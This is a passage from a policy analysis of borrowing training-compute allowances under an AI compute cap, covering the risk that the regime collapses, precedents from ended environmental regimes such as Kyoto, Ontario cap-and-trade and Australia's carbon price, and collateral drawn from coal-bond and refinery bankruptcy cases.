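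A compute regime could have a crisis zone too. Suppose repeal requires three leading developers to campaign together, at a cost of $50 million each, and they consider only what they would save on their debts. If each owes $30 million, none has reason to join, even if the other two will. If each owes $720 million, a developer will join if it expects the other two to campaign and stay out if it doesn't. The regime could therefore survive or be repealed at the same level of debt, depending on what the developers expect of each other. A leaked memo or a hostile speech might be enough to change what all three expect. So might a sudden rise in loan applications, if the regulator published them, because each developer could take it as a sign that the others expected repeal.

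The comparison with Cole and Kehoe's model fails in two ways that matter for policy. First, the crisis in their model starts when lenders refuse to lend, whereas a crisis in a compute regime could start with a rush to borrow, which the regulator could help contain by refusing to lend. Second, Cole and Kehoe found that a government can protect itself by borrowing for longer, because less of its debt then comes due at once. Longer compute loans would add to the risk, because they leave more debt outstanding at any time and give the regime more time to collapse before repayment.

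### Who would want the regime to last

Debt also gives rivals that never borrowed a reason to defend the regime, because they want the regulator to collect repayment. Developers with banked allowances have a reason too, since they would lose those allowances if the regime collapsed.

Private loans would give the regime stronger defenders. So far the regulator has been the lender, and the public, which is owed the later reduction, lobbies weakly because each person has little at stake. If developer B instead lent A 60 units of its own allowance and expected 72 back, A would gain about as much from the regime's collapse as B would lose, so their lobbying might roughly cancel out. The loan also would not raise the industry's total, because B would train with 60 fewer units in the year that A trained with 60 more.

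B would also have to account for p when setting the interest rate. If a unit were worth the same to B in both years and B saw a 50% chance of collapse, B would want at least 100% interest. Private lenders would therefore charge more, or stop lending, as the regime weakened. Private lending also shares a drawback with trading, which is that the few possible lenders are competitors.

Banked allowances are a less reliable protection. Heijmans and Engström's model implies that companies use up their banked allowances as the end of a scheme approaches. The companies with the most to lose from a collapse could use theirs first, and would then have less reason to oppose it.

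Ordinary citizens might defend a regime that paid them. In Plan A, the Citizen's Dividend would reach $45,000 in 2032, and *plan a by ai 2040* expects it to reduce some of the political risks. According to the same commentary, leading AI companies would dislike Plan A because sharing their research would lose them market share. It also warns that the limit on robots could divide American parties, with Democrats wanting a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a loose one to create wealth. A party that had campaigned for a looser cap would be a natural ally for companies in debt.

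### How long AI rules have lasted

There is no compute cap to learn from, so estimates of p have to rely on other AI rules and on agreements on other subjects. Several prominent AI rules and commitments have been short-lived.

| Rule or commitment | Start | End or weakening | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 15 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | The Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025 | 4 months |
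| Anthropic's commitments to pause | September 2023 | Anthropic dropped them in February 2026 | 29 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | August 2024 | The EU postponed them in July 2026 | 24 months |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If the order had included a cap and a developer had taken out a two-year loan of training allowance on the day Biden signed it, the debt would have disappeared nine months before repayment was due.

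The AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced AI chips, was closer to a quota because it limited the total computing power that companies could send to most countries up to 2027. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. A country that had been able to use its 2027 quota early would have had nothing to repay.

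In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic voluntarily promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, it gave up its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

The EU delayed its rules rather than repealing them. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the first duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date, moved the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028. A similar delay to a compute regime would not cancel a debt, but it might give the borrower another year to wait for the regime to collapse.

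These four cases are weak evidence of how often such rules fail, because they were chosen for having ended or weakened. They lasted about six years in total, which would imply a yearly chance of ending or weakening of almost 50%. American controls on chip exports to China date from October 2022 and still exist, though governments have both loosened and tightened them. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 have also survived so far. Adding these three lowers the estimate to about 25%. Counting only government rules, and only those that ended completely, gives about 16%. The sample is too small and too selective to show which figure is closest, or whether a cap with strong public support would behave like any of these rules.

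Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the people behind Plan A see a roughly 48% chance that an agreement between the United States and China would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be a little over 6% a year. Some of those cases would leave a damaged regime that could still collect debts. But the estimate assumes that the two governments have already made a demanding agreement, and Friedman thinks it takes too little account of why either would keep to that agreement as leaders and relative power changed. He argues that monitoring cannot give a country a reason to stay, even though it can reveal violations.

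In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo ranked a breakdown of the deal as his second most serious worry, after regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake. The cause might have little to do with AI. For example, a war over Taiwan could lead both countries to stop sharing information about their research.

Kokotajlo's team had also played about ten tabletop games that started with the two governments wanting such a deal. In one, the players limited the amount of compute for AI development but didn't monitor how developers used it, which is close to a simple compute cap. After a couple of years, a new administration removed the limits and raced to superintelligence. He recalled that something like this had happened roughly twice. A game is weak evidence about real governments, but this one shows how a cap could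 fail without anyone cheating.

Older treaties give an even wider range. Astral Codex Ten contrasts START and New START, the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The two arms treaties together lasted for decades, until New START expired in 2026. The Iran agreement barely lasted two years. An average life of thirty years corresponds to a yearly risk of ending of about 3%, and an average of two years to about 40%.

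The risk may also change as a regime ages. *plan a by ai 2040* predicts that enforcement will be weak at first and then improve, particularly if reliable lie detectors make it harder for officials to hide cheating. In that case, loans would be riskiest in the first few years, when developers have the smallest reserves. Astral Codex Ten describes a danger that grows over time, because better chips and algorithms may eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware. A cap on large data centres would then achieve little.

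Whether an American cap survives probably depends more on elections than on how old the cap is. Davidson notes that presidents change and that popular support for a pause may fade. Other countries may already expect such changes. In The East is Read's *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, Yan, a Chinese scholar of international relations, predicts that by 2035 America's partners may not expect its foreign policy to stay consistent for more than four years. He is not discussing AI, but partners would have the same doubt about a cap that depended on a treaty.

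This makes the due date of a loan more important than its length. Suppose Congress passed a cap in 2027, and developers saw a 5% chance of collapse in most years but a 40% chance in 2029, when a new president takes office. The run discussed earlier gains a developer $90 million and costs $100 million to repay. If the developer borrowed at the start of 2028 and had to repay by the end of that year, it would decline even an interest-free loan. If it could repay at the end of 2029, it would accept any interest below 58%.

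## What happened to regulatory debts when other regimes ended

Lawmakers can end a regime and still collect what companies owed under it, so a developer that borrows in the hope of a repeal can't count on its debt disappearing with the cap. Among four well-documented environmental regimes that ended, the debt disappeared in three and survived in one.

| Regime and how it ended | Who was short | What they owed | Did the debt survive? | Who gained | Who lost |
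|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol: Canada withdrew, 2011–12 | Canada | 1.3 tonnes from its next limit for each excess tonne | No | The Canadian government | Sellers of carbon credits |
| Ontario cap and trade: new government cancelled it, 2018 | Companies with too few permits | One permit per tonne | Only up to the permits they held | Companies that had put off buying | Companies with spare permits |
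| US vehicle standards: regulator repealed them, 2026 | Manufacturers in deficit | Credits within three years | No | Manufacturers in deficit | Holders of earned or purchased credits |
| Australian carbon price: parliament repealed it, 2014 | Companies yet to surrender enough units | One unit per tonne, or a charge | Yes, for two completed years | All covered companies, on later emissions | Companies left with unused units |

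None of these regimes dealt with AI, and most of the debts were ordinary shortfalls, not loans that a regulator had approved. Four cases are too few to show how often debts survive the end of a regime, but they show what a government has to do to keep one in force.

### Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol was a treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of richer countries. Canada ratified it in 2002, committing to emissions 6% below their 1990 level for 2008–2012, according to the Toronto Star's *Hitting Bottom* (2011). By late 2011 its annual emissions were about a third above the 1990 level. The BBC's *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) reports that Canada had declared four years earlier that it did not intend to meet its commitments.

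A country that expected to exceed its limit could buy credits from countries or projects that had cut emissions by more than they needed to. If it was still over the limit after the period ended, the enforcement branch of a compliance committee set up under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC, 2005) would declare it in breach, require a plan for returning to compliance, and deduct 1.3 times the excess from its limit for the next period.

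A country with a limit of 100 million tonnes that emitted 140 million would therefore lose 52 million tonnes from its next limit. Over the five years between periods, the 30% surcharge equals interest of about 5.4% a year. If Canada's emissions had been a third above the 1990 level throughout the period, it would have exceeded its limit by about 42%. The deduction would have taken more than half of its next limit, if that limit were the same size.

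That deduction depended on a limit that did not exist yet. Countries negotiated their own targets for the second period, so a country with a large debt could ask for a looser target or refuse to accept any. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but did not take on targets for the second period, so the enforcement branch had nothing to deduct from.

In December 2011 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, invoked the country's "legal right to formally withdraw" from the Kyoto Protocol, as the think tank IISD (2011) reported. China Daily (2011) described the decision as saving Canada about $14 billion in penalties. *Canada Formally Abandons Kyoto Protocol* (Curry and McCarthy, 2011) more precisely reports Kent's claim that staying would force Canada to spend about $14 billion on carbon credits from abroad. The $14 billion is better understood as the cost of compliance than as a penalty,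 because the protocol imposed no fines. A government that bought no credits and accepted no second target might have paid almost nothing.

Kent had to act quickly because withdrawal took effect a year after a country gave notice. China Daily reported that Canada had to give notice by the end of 2011 or be legally bound to pay. It gave notice in mid-December and ceased to be a member about two weeks before the five-year period ended.

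International law normally preserves obligations that arose before a country left a treaty. But the Kyoto Protocol limited a country's total emissions over five years, and the enforcement branch could not determine whether a country had exceeded its limit until those years were over. Canada had emitted too much for most of the period, but it withdrew before the period ended, so it did not clearly owe anything when it left.

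A compute treaty could make it harder to leave before repaying by requiring a notice period at least as long as its loans. Suppose a country borrows for a training run in year 1 and repays with a smaller run in year 2. With a one-year notice period, it could give notice on the day it borrows and leave just as repayment begins. A two-year period would bind it until it had finished repaying. Longer notice would help only with a government that wanted to leave lawfully. According to *Canada out of Kyoto* in Maclean's, neither the Conservative government nor its Liberal predecessors had met the Kyoto targets while Canada was still a member.

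### How Ontario cancelled its permits

Ontario's cap-and-trade programme required companies to hand in one permit for each tonne they emitted. The first accounting period was due to run from 2017 to 2020, so no permits were overdue when a new provincial government took office in mid-2018. Some companies had already bought more permits than they needed, while others had put off buying.

An Ontario regulation of 3 July 2018 immediately banned companies from buying, selling or otherwise dealing in permits, according to Naylor Network's *Ontario Cap and Trade Program*. The legislature then passed the Government of Ontario's *Cap and Trade Cancellation Act, 2018* on 31 October. The Act compared the permits in each company's account on 3 July with the emissions that the government attributed to that company.

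Suppose two companies, X and Y, had each emitted 100 tonnes. X held 130 permits, so the government retired 100 of them, as if X had handed them in, and cancelled the other 30. Y held 70, and the government retired them all. The Act did not require Y to buy the missing 30 permits or pay for them.

X could claim compensation for at most 30 permits, and for fewer if it had received more free permits than it needed. For example, if X had received 120 free permits and bought ten, the government would subtract the 20 surplus free permits and compensate it for no more than the ten it had bought. Permits dated 2021 earned no compensation. The Act also excluded market traders, electricity importers, natural gas distributors and petroleum suppliers, unless a later regulation made an exception.

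The law firm Torys, in *Ontario Government Introduces Bill Repealing Cap and Trade* (2018), expected compensation to cover only a small percentage of purchased permits. The government had set aside C$5 million for it, compared with about C$2.9 billion raised at auction, according to ICAP. That comparison overstates the loss, because many of the permits sold at auction covered emissions that companies would have had to pay for anyway. Carbon Pulse's *Ontario government passes amended cap-and-trade cancellation bill, widening allowance compensation* (2018) reported that the legislature amended the bill before passing it, potentially letting more companies claim compensation. The Act blocked everyone else from claiming damages and dismissed any lawsuits already under way.

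The cancellation was in effect a free amnesty for companies like Y, while companies like X lost money because they had prepared early. In a compute regime, a developer that had banked allowances, or lent some to a rival, would be in X's position. Such developers would have good reason to defend the regime, but Ontario's permit holders had the same reason and could not save theirs. The law that cancelled the cap might also cancel a private lender's claim against the borrower.

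### Deficits under the American vehicle standards

The American case is closer to borrowing. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to set greenhouse gas standards for the average emissions of each manufacturer's new vehicles. A manufacturer earned credits if its fleet did better than the standard and ran a deficit if it did worse. EPA gave manufacturers up to three years to offset a deficit, either by selling cleaner vehicles or by buying credits from a competitor.

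A deficit within the three years was not a violation. EPA (2024) reported in November 2024 that all large manufacturers were meeting the standards, but some of them could still have had deficits.

In February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles of every model year, including those already built. Under its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA stopped recognising "positive or negative GHG credit balances" from 20 April. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), manufacturers no longer have to measure, control or report these emissions. Another agency's fuel economy standards stayed in place.

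Suppose two manufacturers each ended 2024 with a deficit of 100 credits. One bought 100 credits to clear its deficit immediately, and the other planned to clear its deficit by building cleaner cars by 2027. After the repeal neither owed anything, but only the first had paid. A third manufacturer that had bought credits in advance for 2027 could no longer use them to meet a greenhouse gas standard. Before the repeal, General Motors warned that the proposed changes could devalue its emissions credits and lead to further write-downs, according to ESG Dive.

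The total manufacturers still owed is hard to establish. The agency removed compliance information from the annual report it published that February, citing the rollback, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *EPA Report* (2026). The same could happen to a compute ledger, and a later government that wanted to revive the debts might struggle to work out who owed what.

The agency had concluded that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to set these standards in response to climate change, so it could hardly keep the deficits and penalise a manufacturer for missing the standards in 2024. A regulator that created a compute cap under a broad older law would run a similar risk, because a successor could decide that the law had never authorised the cap or any loans under it. A successor would find that harder to do if legislation explicitly authorised both.

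The repeal may not be final. Opponents were challenging it in court in March 2026, and *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), an analysis from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, describes a potential conflict with the Supreme Court's decision in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. If a court restored the standards, it or the agency would also have to decide whether to reinstate the old balances. Either way, the vehicles that created the deficits would still be on the road, much as a model trained with borrowed compute would still exist.

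### What Australia collected after repeal

Australia's carbon price covered about 60% of the country's emissions. According to the National Law Review, companies had to surrender one carbon unit for each tonne of emissions, and the law fixed the unit price for three years, starting at A$23 in 2012–13. About 371 organisations were liable, according to JD Supra's *Carbon Tax Repeal Places Spotlight on Price Reductions*.

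Australia's Parliament passed the carbon tax repeal on 17 July 2014 and backdated it to 1 July, the start of a new financial year. Companies owed nothing for emissions from that date. But the *Clean Energy Legislation (Carbon Tax Repeal) Act 2014* kept the old law in force for 2012–13 and 2013–14 "as if that repeal had not happened". Companies had until 2 February 2015 to surrender their remaining units for 2013–14.

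A company that surrendered too few units owed a shortfall charge of 130% of the fixed price for each missing unit. The fixed price for 2013–14 was A$24.15, so a company 1,000 units short would owe about A$31,400. Many companies owed less than a full year's units, because they had already had to surrender units for about three-quarters of their estimated emissions in June.

Parliament had to preserve much of the scheme to collect these debts. The regulator could still issue units for 2013–14, since companies would otherwise have had trouble finding enough to surrender. The registry stayed open, and the rules for measuring emissions, taxing units and appealing against decisions still applied where the old debts required them. On 9 February 2015, a week after the deadline, the regulator had to stop issuing units and cancel any that remained in companies' accounts.

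Parliament's repeal removed the national emissions cap, which would have applied only after the fixed-price years. The scheme would have allowed companies to borrow a small amount only once prices began to float, so none had a loan outstanding. The debts that survived were close to ordinary tax bills, because the regulator could calculate them from past emissions and a known price.

The treatment of free units is a closer parallel to a compute loan. Australia gave free units to heavy emitters that faced foreign competition, and it had to estimate how many each should receive. In a continuing scheme, a regulator can correct an excess by giving the company fewer units the next year. The repeal ended future allocations, so under the Australian Government's *True-up Shortfall Levy (Excise) (Carbon Tax Repeal) Act 2014* and related laws, a company that had received too many free units could owe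 a levy instead, while one that had received too few could get more units.

### What a savings clause can preserve

A savings clause keeps existing rights and obligations in force after a law is repealed. Australia's worked in law because the debts were for completed years and could be settled in money. It probably helped that the government wanted the revenue, and that forgiving late payers would have been unfair to companies that had already surrendered their units.

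Ontario could have written a similar clause, set a price for the 30 permits that Y lacked, and billed Y. But the government had promised to end the programme, and a new charge would have looked like a continuation of it. The two outcomes therefore differed partly for political reasons, and a compute regulator could not count on a hostile government to follow Australia's example.

A duty to train less is harder to preserve after repeal than a debt of money. Suppose the developer that owes 72 units had an allowance of 200 in year 2, and the legislature repeals the cap on the first day of that year. A clause that preserved a duty to "use 72 fewer units" would be meaningless without a starting figure. The developer could announce that it had planned to use 500, train with 428, and claim to have repaid. Nobody could calculate a debt recorded as a share of the allowance either, because the allowance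 would no longer exist.

The legislature could avoid this by preserving the borrower's actual limit of 128 units. An auditor could check compliance with that limit, but if the borrower could otherwise have trained with 500 units, the limit would set it back by about nine months under the earlier formula, instead of the three it had agreed to. Its rivals would have no limit, so the frontier would advance almost as quickly as if the debt had been forgiven. The public would gain very little from a rule that might ruin one company, and the legislature would be under strong pressure to drop it.

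Enforcing the limit would also require compute reports and audits to continue for at least that borrower. Australia needed its registry for only about seven months after repeal, but a five-year compute loan could require a regulator to monitor the borrower for years after it stopped monitoring other companies. A cash payment would avoid most of these problems, so a regulator might want to convert a compute debt into one if the cap ends.

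Even then, the wording of the clause matters. Australia preserved obligations for two named financial years. A compute loan is taken out in year 1 and due in year 2, so if the cap ended between them, a clause covering "obligations for year 1" might or might not include the loan. The law should therefore specify that the borrower incurs the debt on the day it receives the extra allowance, and should give the debt a money value that does not depend on a cap existing in year 2.

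A savings clause in the original law offers some protection if the cap expires, because no new law is needed to preserve the debt. It can also help if a later legislature repeals the cap without mentioning debts. The United States already has a general rule that penalties and liabilities incurred under a federal statute normally survive its repeal unless the repealing law expressly releases them. A court might still have to decide whether a smaller future training allowance counts as a liability. Because the rule applies to statutes, it would not necessarily help if an agency withdrew a cap it had created by regulation.

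A savings clause cannot stop a legislature that is determined to cancel the debt. The law that ends the cap can also repeal the clause, and Ontario showed how thoroughly a legislature can block claims. The clause also doesn't help if the government keeps the cap in law but dismisses the auditors, because the borrower still owes the debt but nobody demands repayment.

Partial protection could still discourage some borrowing. In the earlier example, a developer would gain $90 million from an extra run, and it borrows because a 20% chance of collapse cuts the expected cost of repayment from $100 million to $80 million. If it believed that an equally large money debt would survive half of all collapses, the expected cost would rise to $90 million and it would gain nothing by borrowing. If it were certain that the regime would collapse, it would still borrow, because its expected cost would be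 only $50 million.

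## Financial collateral and how much would be needed

The borrower would put up collateral worth K before the loan starts, get it back after repaying the compute, and lose it otherwise. The regulator would then not have to collect money from the borrower after the regime ends.

### Three kinds of security

American coal companies must restore the land they mine and provide security in case they fail to. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, describes the main forms of security. A company can deposit cash with the regulator, which keeps the money if the company defaults. It can also buy a bond from a surety company, which must pay the amount of the bond if the coal company defaults, unless the regulator lets the surety company restore the land itself.

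With a third-party guarantee, a bank or parent company promises to pay if the borrower does not. The regulator has to demand payment and may have to sue for it. A letter of credit is usually quicker to collect on, because the bank pays once the regulator presents the documents specified in the letter.

All three could secure a compute loan. A surety could repay the compute itself by buying 72 units of allowance from other developers and giving them up on the borrower's behalf.

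### How much collateral makes a borrower repay

If the regime survives, a borrower that defaults loses its collateral as well as F, the value of all the penalties. It therefore repays if (1 + i)R ≤ F + K, so the regulator needs:

K ≥ (1 + i)R − F

In the earlier example, repaying 72 units costs the developer $720 million, while the penalties for default are worth $650 million. Collateral of $70 million makes up the difference. If the regulator catches only 80% of defaults, the collateral needed rises to $250 million.

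When the regime may collapse, the regulator also has to consider whether the developer should want the loan in the first place. The original borrowing condition counted only the repayment the developer expected to make. Collateral adds a cost that can survive a collapse. If s is the chance that the borrower still forfeits its collateral after a collapse, the expected cost of a one-year loan without interest is:

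(1 − p)R + psK

Suppose repayment would cost $100 million, the collateral is also $100 million, and the regime has a 50% chance of collapsing. If the borrower is certain to forfeit its collateral after a collapse, the expected cost of the loan is $50 million for repayment plus $50 million for lost collateral, or $100 million. A developer that would gain $90 million from the extra run turns the loan down. If the chance of forfeiture after a collapse is only 50%, the expected cost is $50 million + $25 million = $75 million, and the developer borrows. With $100 million of collateral, the chance of forfeiture after a collapse, s, would have to be above 80% to deter this developer.

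The regulator could make up for a low s by requiring more collateral. The table shows the amount at which this developer would gain nothing by borrowing.

| Chance of collapse | s = 100% | s = 50% | s = 25% | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $50 million | $100 million | $200 million | No amount is enough |
| 50% | $80 million | $160 million | $320 million | No amount is enough |
| 100% | $90 million | $180 million | $360 million | No amount is enough |

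If the regulator sets K at R/s, it does not need to know p, because the expected cost is R whether or not the developer thinks the regime will last. But it does need to know s. At s = 50%, it would have to demand $200 million in collateral to secure a repayment worth $100 million.

### Keeping the collateral in force after a collapse

The value of s depends mainly on who gets the deposit if nobody acts. If the regulator has to claim the money, the borrower avoids forfeiting it when the regulator is closed. The terms could instead require a bank to hold the deposit until the borrower proves that it has repaid, and to pay it to a named recipient if no proof arrives by a fixed date. After a collapse, a borrower could still recover its deposit by keeping its next run to 128 units and paying a private auditor to confirm it.

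If the cap is repealed, a surety bond protects the lender less than a letter of credit does. A surety generally owes money only if the borrower has failed to meet an obligation, so it could argue that the repeal removed the obligation. A letter of credit is normally independent of the underlying debt. Either one must outlast the loan by long enough for the lender to make a claim.

If forfeited deposits go to the treasury, a government short of money gains by ending the regime. Paying them instead to rival developers that never borrowed, or to a fund for safety research, gives somebody outside the government a reason to sue for them. But Ontario's legislature blocked most claims when it cancelled its carbon permits, and it could have taken back a deposit in the same law. A deposit held at a bank abroad would be harder for the government to take, though it might still put pressure on the bank's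 local business.

Collateral also weakens the borrower's motive to lobby for repeal. With a $720 million deposit and s = 50%, the lobbying campaign described earlier would be worth $36 million to the borrower instead of $72 million. But the borrower would gain a reason to lobby for the return of deposits.

### What carbon debt suggests about the amount

The closest work on collateral for this kind of debt concerns carbon dioxide. In *Emissions trading with clean-up certificates* (February 2026), Lessmann, Gruner and colleagues proposed a permit that lets a company emit a tonne now and obliges it to remove a tonne from the atmosphere later. They call this obligation carbon debt.

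In their model, a regulator sets a budget B for total net emissions up to a final year and issues certificates that carry a total debt D. A share λ of the certificates replaces ordinary permits, and the rest are extra. Cumulative net emissions may never exceed B + (1 − λ)D and must end at B − λD. If B and D are both 14 billion tonnes and λ is 0, emissions can reach 28 billion tonnes but must return to 14 billion, so the certificates only allow borrowing. If λ is 1, emissions never exceed 14 billion tonnes and end at zero.

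The required collateral follows from when companies choose to pay. Technology makes removal cheaper over time, and companies discount future costs at a rate r, so they put removal off. They cannot leave it all to the last year, because removing more carbon at once raises the cost per tonne. Removal therefore starts at some earlier date, T₂. After that date the cost per tonne rises at exactly the rate r, since companies would otherwise move their removals to a cheaper year. A tonne then costs the same in today's money whichever year the company removes it, and that sum is the collateral:

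p₀ = m(T₂) × e^(−rT₂)

Here m(T₂) is the cost of removing a tonne when removal begins. A clean-up certificate sells for the price of an ordinary permit minus p₀.

Lessmann and colleagues apply the model to a hypothetical European Union market that covers all emissions from 2030 to 2100. The budget is 14 billion tonnes, the discount rate is 2%, and a permit costs €155 in 2030. If clean-up certificates replace every permit, net emissions reach zero around 2050 and removal begins around 2081. The model's formulas imply that removing a tonne will then cost about €131. A deposit of €47 made in 2030 would grow to that amount at 2% a year, so the collateral is about 30% of the permit price.

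That percentage depends heavily on technology. It is 13% if costs fall twice as fast and 68% if they do not fall at all. It also depends on the total debt. If the regulator issued certificates for only 2 billion tonnes, the collateral would be about 20% of the permit price in the main scenario, because companies would compete less for removal later.

The calibrated benefits also depend on technology. Lessmann and colleagues measure them as the combined reduction in compliance costs and climate damage, compared with the best market without certificates. In the main scenario, certificates that allow only borrowing bring a gain of about 3%. Combining borrowing with extra removal can bring 4.5% without reducing government revenue, while roughly halving the final carbon budget to 7.2 billion tonnes. If the regulator gives up that revenue, companies would pay for a policy that brings nearly 10%.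 Without technological progress, the gain is at most 0.02%. Most of the benefit in the main scenario therefore comes from the extra removal, which has no equivalent in a compute loan.

The formal model assumes that companies pay and that the regulator keeps its word, but Lessmann and colleagues accept that neither is safe to assume. A company could go bankrupt to escape its carbon debt, or pass the debt to another firm that then goes bankrupt on purpose. To guard against this, a large bank or insurer could guarantee the carbon removal, or a public body could hold the collateral and pay for the removal if the company fails.

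They suggest a European carbon central bank for this second role. It would act as a lender of last resort, in the sense of taking over debts nobody else will honour. It would set the amount of collateral and ensure removal happened even if it cost more than the collateral, so it would need reliable funding of its own. It would also need to be independent, because elected governments would always be tempted to postpone the final year while removal was getting cheaper.

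The comparison with carbon fails for AI first because a smaller training run later leaves the earlier model in place. Removing a tonne of carbon later largely undoes the original emission, apart from the harm done in between. The carbon bank can therefore spend a forfeited deposit on the removal the company promised. A forfeited AI deposit couldn't be used this way because no one sells the removal of a capability.

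Carbon removal is also useful without a carbon market, so a trust could keep buying it after a repeal, whereas allowances for training compute would be worthless once the cap was gone. The model treats future costs as known, which is a bold simplification over seventy years. The value of compute to an AI developer could change greatly even within the year of a loan.

A regulator could still start with the pricing rule, which would set the collateral at what other developers would charge, on the due date, for the allowances the borrower owes. If they would charge $10 million a unit, the collateral for 72 units would be $720 million. That would be enough to buy the allowances if the borrower failed to repay them, provided that the cap still existed and someone was willing to sell.

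### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

American regulators have also accepted a company's own promise to restore its mines, a practice called self-bonding. Among other requirements, a company needed a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or American fixed assets of at least $20 million. It could self-bond up to a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States. GAO found that these checks relied on past financial statements, and that one state might not know what a company had promised another.

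Three of the largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. Together they had $2.2 billion of self-bonds, according to Insurance Journal's *Arch Coal Ends Self-Bonding, Agrees to Fund Future Mine Cleanups* (2016). Fortune (2016) put the total for all American coal companies at $3.9 billion, including $1.2 billion for Peabody and $458 million for Arch. Alpha had about $676 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Alpha Natural Resources Reaches Deal with U.S. to Exit Bankruptcy, Clean-Up Mines* (2016).

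Under the rules, a company that no longer qualified for self-bonding had to find other security or stop mining. In 2015, Wyoming ordered one company to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the company went bankrupt without doing so. The state let it keep mining and accepted a priority claim to $61 million, about 15% of the self-bond. Wyoming Public Media (2016) reported that Peabody told the court it could not keep operating its mines if it had to secure everything it owed. Peabody reached agreements with Wyoming, New Mexico and Indiana that also secured about 15% of its self-bonds, according to Carrier Management (2016).

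The public did not have to pay the $2.2 billion. Arch agreed to end self-bonding as part of its exit from bankruptcy, and Alpha replaced its self-bonds in Wyoming. By October 2017 all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, according to a government review that GAO cites. But for months the states had very little security, and a liquidation could have left them with much of the bill. Demanding more security would have made liquidation more likely. A compute regulator should take collateral before the training run begins, because it would face the same choice if it accepted a developer's own balance sheet as security.

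### The refiner that could not pay for its credits

Philadelphia Energy Solutions (PES), an oil refiner, is a closer parallel because it had in effect borrowed from its regulator. The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners to blend renewable fuel into petrol and diesel or buy credits, each representing a gallon. A refiner can carry a deficit forward for one year, but must then meet both years' obligations in full. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Consent Decree and Environmental Settlement Agreement* (2018), PES carried part of its 2016 obligation into 2017. The combined amount was due on 31 March 2018, but PES filed for bankruptcy that January.

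It owed 467 million credits, which it expected to cost $350 million. Obligations from early 2018 brought the total to more than 560 million credits. The government accepted 138 million, about a quarter of the total, in full settlement. Growth Energy (2018), a trade group of renewable fuel producers that opposed the deal, calculated that the government had forgiven 91% of the overdue credits. It reached that figure by counting 97 million of the 138 million towards the first quarter of 2018, which left only 41 million for the older debt.

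EPA's *PES Holdings, LLC, et. al. Bankruptcy Renewable Fuel Standard Settlement* gives the company's "lack of financial capability" as the reason for the settlement. Reuters' *Philadelphia Energy Solutions Gets Court Nod Over RINs Burden Relief* reports that PES blamed the cost of credits for its problems. Krueger's *Court approves PES bankruptcy settlement* (2018) reports that supporters of the biofuel industry blamed bad management instead.

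PES also had wealthier owners. The regulations made parent companies and joint venture partners liable for a refiner's violations, and Growth Energy argued that this covered the investment firm Carlyle and the oil company Sunoco. The government thought it would win a case against them but released them from liability, citing the risk of litigation. It also worried about closing a refinery that had 1,100 employees and, according to the company, 28% of the East Coast's refining capacity. A wealthy guarantor is therefore little help if the regulator is unwilling to make it pay.

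Under the settlement, PES could not carry deficits forward until after 2022 and had to hand in credits twice a year. It complied until an explosion at the refinery in June 2019. A month later it filed for bankruptcy again, and in September it failed to hand in about 154 million credits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Consent Decree and Environmental Settlement Agreement* (2020) explains that the government considered handing in the credits a duty that bankruptcy could not cancel, while PES considered it an ordinary unsecured debt. They settled before the court decided.

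EPA's *2020 PES Holdings, LLC, et. al. Bankruptcy Renewable Fuel Standard Settlement* says that under the new deal, a trust would buy up to 161.8 million credits. It would spend at most $10 million at first, and at most $22 million if PES won a tax refund. Even $22 million would buy all the credits only if they cost less than 14 cents each, and the company's 2018 estimate had implied a price of about 75 cents. EPA's *Vertex Energy, Inc., Bankruptcy and Environmental Settlement Summary* describes a December 2024 settlement with another refiner that could not pay.

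The fuel programme remained in force, so the PES case is evidence about a borrower's default, not about the collapse of the regime. A leading AI developer may be much less likely to go bankrupt than an ageing refinery. But a start-up that borrowed compute for one decisive training run could end up in a similar position to PES if the model disappointed its customers. Without collateral, the regulator might then have to argue in court over whether borrowed compute legally counts as a debt.

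### Uncertain values and strategic leads

Even proper collateral can turn out to be too small. Coal companies forfeited more than 450 securities between July 2007 and June 2016, according to GAO. The money covered the cost of restoration in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, and officials did not yet know in the rest. A compute regulator would have a harder estimate to make, because what training capacity will be worth to one company a year ahead is less predictable than the cost of moving earth and planting trees.

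| Value of a unit in year 2 | Cost of repaying 72 units | Collateral needed if F is $650 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $360 million | None |
| $10 million | $720 million | $70 million |
| $15 million | $1,080 million | $430 million |
| $30 million | $2,160 million | $1,510 million |

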